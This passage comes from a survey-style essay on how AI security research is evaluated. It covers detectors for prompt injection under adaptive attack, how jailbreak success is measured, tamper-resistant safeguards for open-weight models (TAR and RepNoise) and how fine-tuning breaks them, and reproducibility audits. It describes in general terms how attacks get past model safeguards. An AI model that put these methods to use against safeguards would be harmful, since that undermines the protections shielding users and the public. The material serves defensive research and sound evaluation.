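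These rates are mostly higher than the rates for agents with no defence, but the defences probably didn't make things worse, because Zhan and colleagues used only ordinary attacks on the undefended agents. A fair comparison would need equally strong attacks on both.

Both teams re-tested the detector from the company Protect AI and reached the same conclusion about it. Zhan and colleagues found that it caught 61% of ordinary attacks, but only 1% of adaptive attacks on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama agent. Because the two teams used different attacks, models and benchmarks, their agreement is better evidence than either result alone.

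Researchers from AI, security, privacy and NLP also met in person at a seminar in November 2025, which Günnemann, Laskov and colleagues describe in *Security and Privacy of Large Language Models*. Ilia Shumailov, who worked on the twelve re-tests, told the seminar that effective and practical defences against prompt injection were still limited. Giovanni Cherubin of Microsoft argued that every current approach to defence had inherent limitations.

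### Why success rates are hard to compare

Early jailbreak studies searched a model's answer for certain phrases, and many later tests counted anything other than a refusal as a success. StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark, was partly a response to this. Its creators objected that a model can fail to refuse and still give a harmless answer, as *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* notes. They compiled rules that several AI developers had in common before collecting harmful requests. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, a position paper at ICML 2026, recommends that new datasets do the same.

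Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests that another team had written to break AI companies' rules, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. The other team had reported attack success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but answering an acceptable request is not a failure by the model.

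Many safety evaluation datasets are small. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* reports that common ones contain 100 to 500 requests, and that some researchers use as few as 40. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 42% to 58%. Two defences with measured attack success rates of 45% and 55% on a dataset of that size might be equally good.

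Most researchers now use a language model as a judge to decide whether an answer is harmful. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* compared two popular judges, one of them from StrongREJECT, on more than five million answers. The success rates they produced differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% across models. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) used 11 judges to compare the safety of answers from different sources, and found that apologetic wording alone could skew the judges' preferences by up to 98%.

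A judge can make two equally safe systems look different even if it's equally accurate on both. Let r be the true success rate, h the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the measured rate is

measured rate = h × r + f × (1 − r)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. If the judge labels 90% of successful attacks and 30% of failed attacks on one system as successes, the measured success rate is 60%. If those figures are 76% and 16% on the other system, the measured rate is 46%. Readers would see a gap of 14 percentage points even though the true success rates are the same.

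Researchers found that judges wrongly counted more attacks as successful against models trained with Circuit Breakers than against ordinary models. This error would make the defence look weaker than it is, which is one reason it was useful that Nasr and colleagues checked their results by hand. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* suggests checking about 100 answers for every new attack or defence.

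Someone may get a harmful answer from a model just by repeating the request. Chouldechova and colleagues sent a Llama 2 model unaltered harmful requests 50 times each, at a setting that made its answers more random. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one answer as harmful. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on that model, and many scored below 60%. The judges weren't identical, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a new jailbreak adds little if it can't beat simple repetition.

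The average success rate for a single attempt doesn't show how much repeated attempts increase the danger. One model might always answer the same 20% of harmful requests and never answer the rest, while another answers every harmful request 20% of the time. Both have a success rate of 20% for one attempt. Over 49 attempts, the share of requests answered at least once stays at 20% for the first model but rises to more than 99.99% for the second (1 − 0.8⁴⁹). Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this, in which more random settings hardly changed the rate for one attempt, except at the extreme, but greatly increased the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts.

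Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and its mistakes are independent, it has a 39% chance of counting at least one of 50 harmless answers as a successful attack.

Testing with too few attempts can be just as misleading. *Adaptive Adversaries*, a 2026 benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li, let an attacking model see each response and change its approach. The attacker's success rate was 0–1% when only its first attempt was counted.

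**Model versions and settings.** *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* reports results for the GCG attack on one Llama 3.1 model under several reasonable set-ups. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, depending on details such as conversation formatting and the model's numerical precision. Without the standard system message, it fell to 47%. Researchers could easily mistake a difference this size for the effect of a defence. Companies also update commercial models without announcing it, so a later team may be unable to test the same model.

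Prompt injection is easier to score than jailbreaks, because software can check whether an agent sent an email or deleted a file. But the automatic checks in the competition run by Nasr and colleagues sometimes failed, and human judges had to settle appeals.

### Why images were easier

*Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, also a position paper at ICML 2026, argues that problems with language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the older problems with image classifiers. Researchers could justify limiting how much an attacker changed an image, because replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog doesn't fool the classifier. A chatbot should refuse to explain how to build a bomb however the user asks, so there is no natural limit on the input. Some threat models even let the attacker retrain the model.

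Strong tests are harder to design for text than for images. With images, software could follow the gradient and usually found better attacks than a person could. Text is made of discrete tokens, which makes gradients harder to use, and nobody has a formula for harmfulness that software could maximise. People therefore still find many of the best jailbreaks, and paying experts to attack a defence costs more than running a program overnight. An evaluation can also overrate a defence. If the defence's filter resembles the judge that scores the answers, it will block whatever the judge would have counted as harmful and get a nearly perfect score, even if both miss the same harmful answers.

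One reply is that researchers are finally working on real security. Gilmer and colleagues' complaint about unrealistic attackers doesn't apply to a stranger who emails someone's AI assistant. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* accepts that demonstrating a real danger is useful even without a precise definition of harm. It asks researchers to say whether they are doing that or studying a narrow, well-defined problem for scientific understanding, and asks others to judge the paper accordingly. This would help reviewers at any conference, since a result on a toy problem needs precise measurement and a warning about a product needs a realistic attacker.

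*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* calls for compulsory guidelines for each subfield, arguing that authors are less likely to take general advice seriously when it doesn't suit their work. It says reviewers should reject papers that ignore the guidelines. Its recommendations include larger datasets, several judges, and equal budgets when comparing attacks. Some of this would take a lot of compute, since GCG alone runs the model about 256,000 times per request at its usual settings. The paper acknowledges that universities may struggle to afford larger tests and that small datasets are enough to detect large effects. For example, 50 requests are enough to rule out chance as the explanation for a jump from 2% to 96%. Reviewers of a defence paper would usually learn more by asking for a stronger attack than by asking for more requests.

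## Tamper-resistant open models and a refutation at the same conference

Someone who attacks a chatbot through its maker's website can change only what the model reads. If the maker publishes the model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, an attacker can download the model and change it too, usually by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. A few steps of fine-tuning can stop a model from refusing harmful requests, and the developer can't monitor or recall the downloaded copies. A *tamper-resistant* safeguard is meant to keep working after such changes.

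In 2025, ICLR published both a paper presenting a tamper-resistant safeguard and a paper disputing how well it worked. The two teams tested the safeguard very differently. Both papers were subject to the same conference rules, so the rules can't explain the difference.

### What the defences promised

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), mainly to keep models from helping people make weapons. Their attacker has the weights and a modest computing budget, enough for perhaps 500 steps of fine-tuning, each of which adjusts the weights once using a small batch of examples. They assume the attacker won't spend a large fraction of what it cost to train the model, since anyone with that much money could train a model without safeguards. Their threat model excludes jailbreaks.

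TAR first scrambles the model's internal representation of dangerous material, then rehearses attacks. In each of 750 rounds, the software simulates fine-tuning attacks of up to 64 steps and adjusts the original weights θ to make such attacks less effective. It tries to minimise

λ₁ × (average of L₁(attack(θ)) over the simulated attacks) + λ₂ × L₂(θ)

L₁ is low when the attacked model's predictions on dangerous text are still as uncertain as possible. L₂ is low when the defended model keeps its ordinary abilities, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between them.

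Tamirisa and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions aren't hazardous themselves, but a model that can't answer them probably lacks the expertise to do much harm. A Llama 3 model with no defence answered 70.5% of the biosecurity questions correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing. With TAR, it scored 28.1% before any attack and averaged 35.2% across 26 different fine-tuning attacks. Four rival methods each averaged more than 61% after the attacks. TAR also sharply reduced the model's accuracy on general knowledge, from 67.3% to 54.7%.

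Results varied widely around the average. After 18 of the 26 attacks, accuracy on biosecurity was 30% or less, but six attacks raised it above 50%. An attacker can choose the best attack, which raised accuracy to 68%, almost as high as with no defence.

RepNoise, which Rosati and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2024, works in a similar way. It trains a model to make its internal representations of harmful questions look like random noise. RepNoise's threat model also covers only fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues reported that a model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but acknowledged that more aggressive training settings could defeat the defence.

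### Running the same attacks again

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-tested both defences. They chose these two because both papers clearly defined their threat models and explained what would count as failure. They kept to those threat models, used the models that the inventors had released, and began with the inventors' own code. Then they changed one thing at a time:

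| What they changed | RepNoise | TAR, biosecurity questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random order of the training examples, over five runs | At two of three training settings, the worst run was about as harmful as a model with no defence | Each of three attacks exceeded 60% accuracy in its best run, though two had originally failed completely and one had reached about 45% |
| Widely used training software in place of the inventors' own | As vulnerable as a model with no defence | Attacks were generally more stable and successful |
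| Small changes to the training settings | Not a main test | An attack that had sometimes failed now worked consistently |
| Format of the questions, with no fine-tuning at all | Not a main test | An early version rose from about 25% to over 45% |
| Fine-tuning on harmless material | Harmful answers largely returned | Accuracy largely recovered |

The first row is the most awkward for the inventors, because Qi and colleagues only reran the old attacks. The published results fell within the range they observed, so nobody had misreported anything. But the original RepNoise code presented the examples in the same order every time, and a single run can't show how much the results vary by chance. That variation matters because an attacker can repeat the attack and needs only one success.

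The last row casts doubt on how these defences work. The inventors of both methods described them as removing or "unlearning" harmful information. If the information had really gone, training on material that doesn't contain it shouldn't bring it back. At least some of it was probably still in the models, but hidden. Tamirisa and colleagues had a more encouraging result for TAR, whose biosecurity score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1% after fine-tuning on economics texts. Both results can be true, since the teams used different data and training settings, but a developer would need to know about both before relying on the more encouraging one.

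Qi and colleagues also found ordinary mistakes in the RepNoise evaluation. About three-quarters of the test questions appeared in the data that the inventors had used to train and attack the defence.

The critics also objected to the use of averages. An early version of the TAR paper reported results against 28 "adversaries", but in the biosecurity test, 20 of them used the same dataset and basic approach with different settings. Both teams found that a common form of fine-tuning that needs little compute got past TAR, but it made up only 2 of the 28, so it hardly affected the mean.

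Qi and colleagues recommend repeating each attack with different random seeds, which determine the order of examples and other chance details, and reporting the worst result for the defence. They also recommend using well-tested attack software, checking for side effects on a wide range of tasks, and designing attacks for the particular defence. They advise researchers who can't test every kind of tampering to narrow their claims, as safe certifiers do. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can resist an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, which is useful to know even though no safe is unbreakable.

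### What the TAR team changed

In an appendix to the final paper, Tamirisa and colleagues accepted two of the criticisms and traced the problems to bugs. Their supposedly harmless training data had contained a lot of text on the dangerous topics. They cleaned it and trained new models, whose scores no longer jumped when the format of the questions changed. Qi and colleagues confirmed that the updated model no longer had this problem, but found it overly sensitive to ordinary biology questions.

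The second bug was in the software that loads training data. It had overridden the random seeds, so the attacks in the test presented examples in orders already used to train the defence. With the bug fixed, results after 1,000 steps varied between runs, as Qi and colleagues had found, but resistance for the first 500 steps remained consistent in nearly all the attacks.

As a result, Tamirisa and colleagues made their main claim much smaller. According to Qi and colleagues, the paper had claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. The final version claims "hundreds of steps". The first version was posted in August 2024 and the latest revision in February 2025.

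The final paper's attacks last 500 steps by default, while the original attacks that Qi and colleagues re-ran lasted 1,000. A sceptic could object that the team shortened the test until the defence passed. But the final paper also graphs the variation at 1,000 steps, so readers can see where the protection becomes unreliable, and that is a fair way to narrow a claim. The explanation would have been better in the main text, since ICLR doesn't require reviewers to read appendices. The conclusion still calls TAR the first method "robust under the rigorous red-teaming evaluation that we consider", which is generous given that six of the 26 attacks pushed accuracy above 50%.

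Resistance to hundreds of steps also offers limited protection. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that even an attack lasting thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. TAR might stop someone from removing a safeguard by accident, or discourage an attacker who gives up easily, but it wouldn't do much to stop a competent group that wanted to build a weapon.

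### Tamper resistance in 2026

More recent tests have been broader but not much more encouraging. *TamperBench* (Hossain, 2026) evaluated 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. The benchmark searches for the most effective settings for each attack on each model, which addresses one of the main weaknesses Qi and colleagues identified. Defences that developers add during safety training largely failed.

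A different approach is to keep the model from learning dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filters such material out of the data used for *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a huge collection of text. This should be more durable than hiding knowledge the model already has, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites it as an example of resistance to thousands of steps of fine-tuning. An attacker can still try to teach the model the missing material.

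Some researchers now think that the threat model was too narrow. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, which ICML listed in 2026, argues that people who run a model on their own computers may not need to change its weights, because they can manipulate its prompts or internal representations with fewer resources. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, also listed by ICML, reports that attacks without retraining raised success rates against several defences from under 10% to between 16% and 97%. Tamirisa and colleagues had explicitly excluded jailbreaks, so this doesn't contradict their claim. But a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to consider both kinds of attack.

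Most technical reports that developers publish on leading open-weight models include no tampering tests, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. The only exception it identifies is OpenAI's gpt-oss, for which researchers reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

### Can a conference accept both papers?

ICLR could accept both papers without contradicting itself, because its reviewers are supposed to judge whether each paper supports its own claims, not whether it agrees with every other accepted paper. Publishing the claim of resistance to 5,000 steps next to a paper showing that some attacks succeed within 1,000 would have been inconsistent, but the final claims mostly fit together. TAR makes many attacks of a few hundred steps much harder, but it doesn't durably protect against someone who keeps trying.

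The two papers also differ in their aims. Tamirisa and colleagues wanted to show that progress was possible on a problem some people considered hopeless, and a large improvement over earlier methods is good evidence of that. Qi and colleagues asked whether developers and policymakers could depend on the result. They acknowledged that these early defences were useful contributions and might make attacks harder in some cases.

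The refutation's abstract on ICLR's website contains a caution "against over-reliance on such methods in their current state", while the published paper has a milder call for "more careful characterization" of their limits. The evidence supports both, but the caution is more useful to someone deciding whether to release a model.

Who ran the tests probably matters more here than the venue. Qi's team included Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr. The TAR team also had experience with attacks, since Andy Zou was lead author of the paper that introduced the GCG jailbreak. But the TAR team was testing its own defence.

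The teams' exchange was also unusually productive. Each team thanked members of the other in its paper, and the TAR team corrected its work before the final version. RepNoise had already appeared at NeurIPS, so someone who reads only the conference paper may never learn about the re-test.

### A separate track for refutations

*Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, a position paper by Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), argues that reviewers will inevitably accept some misleading or incorrect papers, and that machine learning conferences have no robust process for dealing with them afterwards. It proposes that conferences create a prominent, reputable track for work that challenges earlier research, and includes a sample submission about a paper that ICLR chose for an oral presentation in 2025.

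A new track may still be needed, even though Qi and colleagues got their re-test into the main programme. They covered two defences, drew general lessons about evaluation, and stressed that the two methods weren't the point. A short paper that breaks a single defence would be harder to publish, especially now that USENIX Security has stopped accepting replications.

A special track could still make things worse. If researchers came to see it as less prestigious, they would send their best critiques to the main track and only the weaker ones to the special track. Some researchers might target famous papers or rivals. Reviewers would have to understand two pieces of work, and the people who know the original best are its authors, who have an interest in the outcome. The organisers could invite the authors to reply without giving them a vote, and publish the reply alongside the critique.

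A track devoted to refutations would also exclude re-tests that fail to break a defence. NeurIPS's call for reproduction and replication studies seems better suited to these. Conferences could also link each accepted paper to any later critique or re-test they publish, which would take little effort and immediately help readers of the RepNoise paper.

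## Audits of method and reproducibility in published papers

Re-tests of a few well-known defences are weak evidence about the thousands of papers that nobody has re-tested. Audits are better evidence, because researchers choose the papers by a rule and check each one the same way. Teams have audited papers in security, machine learning and NLP, mostly looking for missing code, failed runs and common mistakes in method. The teams didn't count how often authors had tested a defence against an adaptive attack.

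### Four questions about a result

Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) complained in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by “Reproducible”?* that it is often unclear what a paper means by the word, and sorted research on reproducibility into eight topic areas. For safety claims, four questions are especially easy to confuse.

Suppose a team builds a filter to protect an email assistant from prompt injection. They test it on 200 published attacks, 4 of which succeed, and claim the filter makes the assistant secure.

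| Question | Answer for this invented filter |
|---|---|
| Does an artifact exist? | Yes, the code, the model and all 200 attacks are online |
| Does it run? | Yes, a stranger can run it in ten minutes |
| Does it give the reported numbers? | Yes, 4 of the 200 attacks succeed again |
| Do the numbers support the claim? | No, because 140 of 200 attacks succeed once someone designs them for this filter |

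The paper is fully reproducible, but its main claim is false. Running the same 200 attacks a hundred more times wouldn't reveal the problem.

NLP researchers make a similar distinction. *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (2022) cites work by Cohen and colleagues that treats reproducing a value, a finding and a conclusion as three different things. Here, other researchers could reproduce the value (2%) and the finding that the filter stops most of these attacks, but not the conclusion that it makes the assistant secure.

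The match between a paper and its code needs checking. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) points out that some artifact badges certify only that the code can produce results, not that it produced the numbers in the paper. The evaluation supplied with Sabre gave a different accuracy from the published one, and Carlini doubted that this code had produced the paper's numbers.

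A missing artifact doesn't mean that a result is wrong. *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) describes Edward Raff's attempt to rebuild the methods of 255 papers without looking at the authors' code. He succeeded with 63.5% of them, counting a paper as a success if he could confirm at least three-quarters of its claims. When the original authors helped, the rate was 85%.

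### Running ten years of security code

In *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, presented at ACM CCS, Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023) audited machine learning papers from the four leading security conferences. They tried to find every paper from 2013 to 2022 that trained and evaluated a model. Two people searched each year's papers, and the team ended up with 744. They then looked for code by checking links in the papers and searching online.

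When the auditors found code, they followed its instructions and spent up to an hour fixing problems. If they had to train a model, they stopped after ten hours. They counted a result as reproduced if it came within 5% of the published figure.

| Conference | Papers | Code available | Code didn't run | Same results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM CCS | 236 | 96 (41%) | 53 | 19 |
| USENIX Security | 232 | 92 (40%) | 53 | 21 |
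| NDSS | 152 | 49 (32%) | 30 | 8 |
| IEEE S&P | 124 | 61 (49%) | 30 | 11 |

The remaining code ran but gave different results, or lacked something the team needed for a comparison. The team reproduced the results of 59 papers, about 20% of those with code and 8% of the full set.

The 8% doesn't measure how many papers are right. Code from 2013 could have stopped working over almost a decade as the software it depended on changed. Some models need months of training, so a ten-hour limit could easily produce a worse result. Olszewski and colleagues tried to be generous by recording the more positive of two reviewers' outcomes. But many of the failures were avoidable. Some authors left out files or didn't say which software versions they had used, and one program that was supposed to demonstrate an improvement in performance output only "DONE!".

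Olszewski and colleagues also examined whether artifact evaluation committees had led more authors to share code. They compared papers from before 2020 with later ones and found no statistically significant difference (p = 0.068). This is weak evidence against the committees, because only USENIX Security had one during those years and including the other three conferences could only have diluted its effect. Among USENIX papers with code, those that went through artifact evaluation were more likely to have code that worked, although their authors had volunteered and may have been more careful to begin with.

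The team followed the instructions for 19 papers that USENIX had evaluated in 2022 and agreed with the committee's badges for 15 of them. Most of the disagreements came from access permissions and software packages.

The audit did not assess whether the numbers supported the claims. Olszewski and colleagues say they couldn't check whether the code was correct, and warn that "bad code that leads to erroneous claims will propagate throughout a reproducibility study". They would have counted a defence evaluated with a broken attack as successfully reproduced if the attack failed in the same way again.

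Newer security papers have more artifacts, but an artifact doesn't always include code. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) collected 1,892 artifacts from papers at the same four conferences from 2023 to 2025 and found that 504 (27%) contained no source code. Chen (2026), in *From Runnable to Verifiable*, audited 104 papers from 2023 to 2026 about using language models and agents to confirm software vulnerabilities. Of these papers, 59 had publicly reachable artifacts. In a sample of 18, ten completed their declared workflow as supplied, and one more did so after repairs to its software environment.

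Chen also checked some of the results against a patched version of the vulnerable software. This is a good way to test whether a number supports a claim. If a tool reports the same vulnerability in the patched version, its original report wasn't good evidence that the vulnerability existed.

### Mistakes that survive a successful rerun

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) checked 30 papers for ten mistakes in method, which it called pitfalls. The papers came from the previous ten years of the four leading security conferences, and all used machine learning for tasks such as detecting malware. Two reviewers from a team of six assessed each paper, and a third helped to resolve disputes. The reviewers mostly agreed with each other and gave authors the benefit of the doubt.

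Every paper had at least three pitfalls. The most common was *sampling bias*, where the data don't represent the real problem. It affected 90% of the papers at least partly. *Data snooping*, where a model learns from information it wouldn't have in practice, affected 73%.

Arp and colleagues demonstrated sampling bias with DREBIN, a method for detecting malicious Android apps. DREBIN caught 96.4% of the malicious apps when they came from Chinese app stores and the harmless ones came from Google Play, but only 84.6% when all the apps came from Google Play. In the first test, one of the strongest signs of a harmless app was the address play.google.com, so DREBIN had partly learned to recognise which store an app came from. Rerunning that test would reproduce the 96.4% figure without revealing the bias.

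Measuring accuracy nearly hid the problem, because harmless apps outnumbered malicious ones by ten to one and accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. Safety researchers can make the same mistake when they evaluate a detector for prompt injections. If only one message in 101 is an attack, a detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary messages will raise about 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks it catches. Users may well turn it off, even though those rates sound excellent.

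More than half of the papers also had an inappropriate threat model, which in this audit means the authors hadn't properly considered attacks on the machine learning itself. This is surprising at security conferences, since malware writers have an obvious reason to study malware detectors. ACM CCS now requires a threat model in its machine learning track, but this probably wouldn't help much because most of these papers would belong in other tracks.

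Arp and colleagues chose papers they considered representative rather than sampling at random, so the percentages are only a rough guide to the field. Even with random selection, a result of 50% from 30 papers would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. The team also asked 135 of the papers' authors for their opinion of the findings. The 49 who replied agreed 63% of the time on average, and all accepted that their own paper might have at least one pitfall.

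Evertz, Risse and colleagues did a similar audit of language model research in *Chasing Shadows* (2025), published at NDSS 2026. They searched four security and four software engineering conferences from 2023 and 2024, and included all 72 papers they found in which a language model was essential to work on security or safety. About half were about the security and safety of the models themselves, and the rest used models for tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. Fifteen researchers checked the papers for nine pitfalls, with two researchers assigned to each paper. They found at least one pitfall in every paper, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls.

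The most common problem was an unspecified model version. A name such as "GPT-4" can refer to several versions. In 73.6% of the papers, readers couldn't tell exactly which model had been used, and none of those papers acknowledged this.

Evertz and colleagues gave models a secret key and made 1,000 attempts to extract it from each model version. The attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time against one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% against a later one. If a researcher tested the later version without a defence and the earlier version with one, the attack success rate would fall by more than two-thirds even if the defence did nothing.

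Openly available models have the same problem, because people often share compressed copies that store the model's numbers less precisely. The attacks succeeded 18% of the time against one full-precision copy of CodeLlama and 70% against its most compressed version. For a copy of Llama 2, though, the rate fell from 6% to 2%. Authors need to report compression, because readers can't correct for it by assuming that it always makes a model more vulnerable to attack.

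In 47% of the papers, the authors extended their conclusions to models they hadn't tested. Someone who tries a defence on one small Llama model, for example, might claim that it protects language models in general. Reviewers can easily catch this mistake by comparing the title and abstract with the list of models tested.

The audit found *data leakage*, where a model may have seen the test questions during training, in 65% of the papers. This figure is less convincing, and the true one may be quite a bit lower. More than half of the cases were only "likely", for example because the test data had been online before the model's training ended. When Evertz and colleagues tried to get seven models to reproduce material from one well-known dataset, none could.

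None of the nine pitfalls is about weak attacks. A paper could avoid all of them and still claim that a defence is secure after testing it only on static attacks. Evertz and colleagues also combined the results from security and software engineering, so readers can't compare even those two fields.

### From checklists to coding agents in machine learning

*Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) traces machine learning researchers' organised efforts to improve reproducibility from an ICML workshop in 2017 to a Reproducibility Challenge at ICLR in 2018, in which volunteers tried to reproduce conference papers.

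*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes the programme NeurIPS ran in 2019, which included a code submission policy, a reproducibility challenge and a checklist for authors. Hicsonmez and colleagues count 173 papers in the challenge, compared with 1,427 accepted at the conference that year. The challenge later continued independently and became an official NeurIPS track in 2026. The track's call for submissions includes rigorous confirmation of earlier results.

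Code sharing at the big conferences has recently declined. Hicsonmez and colleagues used software to look for public code from papers accepted between 2021 and 2025 at ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and two computer vision conferences, CVPR and ICCV. The share of papers with code fell at all five in 2025, to between about 40% and 50% depending on the venue, and had been falling since 2023 at ICLR and CVPR. The decline doesn't seem to come from a shift towards theory, since the share of papers on experimental topics rose over the same period. The audit didn't run any of the code, so it shows only whether code exists.

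Coding agents have made it possible to audit many more papers. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and the research site AlphaXiv set out to reproduce the main claims of every ICML 2026 paper. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants used agents to examine 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge assessed their records and accepted at least one claim as verified in 51% of the papers, and all the claims in 266 papers (12%). It found at least one claim false or contested in 23%.

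That 23% could easily be too high. The organisers extracted 35,908 claims, about 16 per paper. If the agents and the judge together wrongly rejected 1% of true claims, and these errors were independent across claims, about 15% of completely correct papers would have at least one claim marked false (1 − 0.99¹⁶). Different teams also got conflicting results for 242 papers. In one case, the organisers withdrew an accusation after finding that the reproduction had compared running times in different units.

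The participants also chose which papers to examine and often had little computing power. According to Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026), the first 750 applicants would get $20 in computing credit. This might be enough to rerun a small classifier, but a serious attack on a large language model could cost far more. An agent with a small budget might therefore report that a defence works when the agent's own attack was too weak to break it.

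*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes a smaller and more careful audit of 36 papers at the STAI-X conference. Authors stated which results their code should reproduce and disclosed any limitations. An AI agent then checked 133 tables and figures, and human reviewers decided whether to ask the authors for corrections.

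The agent failed to reproduce 85 of the 133 results, but it judged that 68 of these failures required no action from the authors, for instance because they had explained in advance that the data were private or that the full experiment took too long. It also found problems with three results that it had reproduced successfully. The reviewers raised 20 issues across ten papers and eventually closed them all, although some results remained unverified. A failed run therefore doesn't necessarily indicate a mistake, and the same caution applies to the much harsher figures from security.

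### What NLP authors report and what human judges decide

NLP organisers have asked authors about reproducibility since 2020. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed 10,405 anonymous responses to an early checklist. Authors reported more details, such as model settings and summary statistics, after the checklist was introduced. Papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted.

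Only 46% of submissions claimed to release their code. Reviewers gave these papers reproducibility scores 8% higher than those of other papers, the largest difference for any item on the checklist. But the scores reflect reviewers' opinions about whether the work could be reproduced, which the study did not test. The link with acceptance is also hard to interpret, because the checklist may have improved some papers, or careful authors may both write better papers and answer "yes" to more items.

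Magnusson and colleagues found that submissions with new data were 5% less likely to be accepted, and that reviewers rated them as slightly less reproducible. This could be a problem for safety research, which needs new data on attacks and on languages other than English. Magnusson and colleagues suggested a separate checklist for data collection.

Code doesn't help much in reproducing evidence that comes from people. A researcher can rerun a classifier, but repeating a survey requires new participants and the original questions and instructions. In the ReproHum project, different laboratories repeat human evaluations from earlier NLP papers. *ReproHum #0087-01* (2024), for example, reports on a repeated evaluation of computer-written explanations for fact-checks.

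The organisers struggled to find studies they could repeat. Belz and colleagues listed the obstacles in the title of a 2023 paper, "Missing information, unresponsive authors, experimental flaws", and called it impossible to assess the reproducibility of earlier human evaluations. It helps when the original researchers cooperate. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023) acknowledges the original researchers' help in repeating a human evaluation of software that detects translation errors.

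In safety research, people often judge whether an attack has succeeded. The dispute over TextFooler's altered sentences was largely about such judgements, which changed when researchers asked the question differently. If a paper doesn't give the exact question people were asked, other researchers can't tell whether a different result means the original was wrong.

*On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review of concerns about how NLP researchers evaluate their work, notes that software can have bugs even when its results reproduce. It recommends testing the software as well as sharing it.

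### Do published attackers resemble real ones?

A paper can pass all these checks and still defend against attacks that don't happen in practice. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) compares published threat models with what attackers actually do. The team presented it at the first SaTML conference, after a seminar where people from industry had said that "real attackers guess".

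A review of all 1,549 papers at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021 found 88 about attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Of these, 78 considered only deep learning. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted the cost of human effort. Half of the 88 had public code.

"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" also examines real systems. A security company provided about 9,000 web pages from July 2022 that its phishing detector had been unsure about. Most were unlike anything in the training data, and others used tricks known for decades. Facebook checked for spam with several layers of software, many of which didn't use deep learning. An attacker would have to get past every layer, while researchers usually attack a single model.

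In a 2021 contest to fool phishing detectors, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team needed 608. But the third-placed team was the first to submit a solution, and the winners were the last. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. An attacker who cares more about time than queries might prefer the third-placed team's approach.

The evidence that attackers don't use mathematical attacks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The phishing sample contained only pages that the detector was unsure about. A very good attack would make the detector confident that a page was safe, so the page wouldn't have appeared in the sample. The team also found no such attacks in a public database of AI incidents, but victims may not notice or report them. The team acknowledges in its slides that it can't yet prove the claim.

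Apruzzese and colleagues still make a useful case for describing the whole system and estimating what an attack would cost. They also argue that a defence can be worthwhile even if it works only against attackers with limited knowledge, because these attackers are more common. This doesn't conflict with the demand for adaptive attacks, as long as authors claim protection only against such attackers.

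*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, extended this comparison to the six most studied attacks in AI security. It appeared at USENIX Security in 2024, so at least some security reviewers welcome criticism of the threat models their field uses.

### Can anyone compare the three fields?

The figures for code sharing look surprisingly similar across security, machine learning and NLP:

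| Audit | Papers | What the auditors counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
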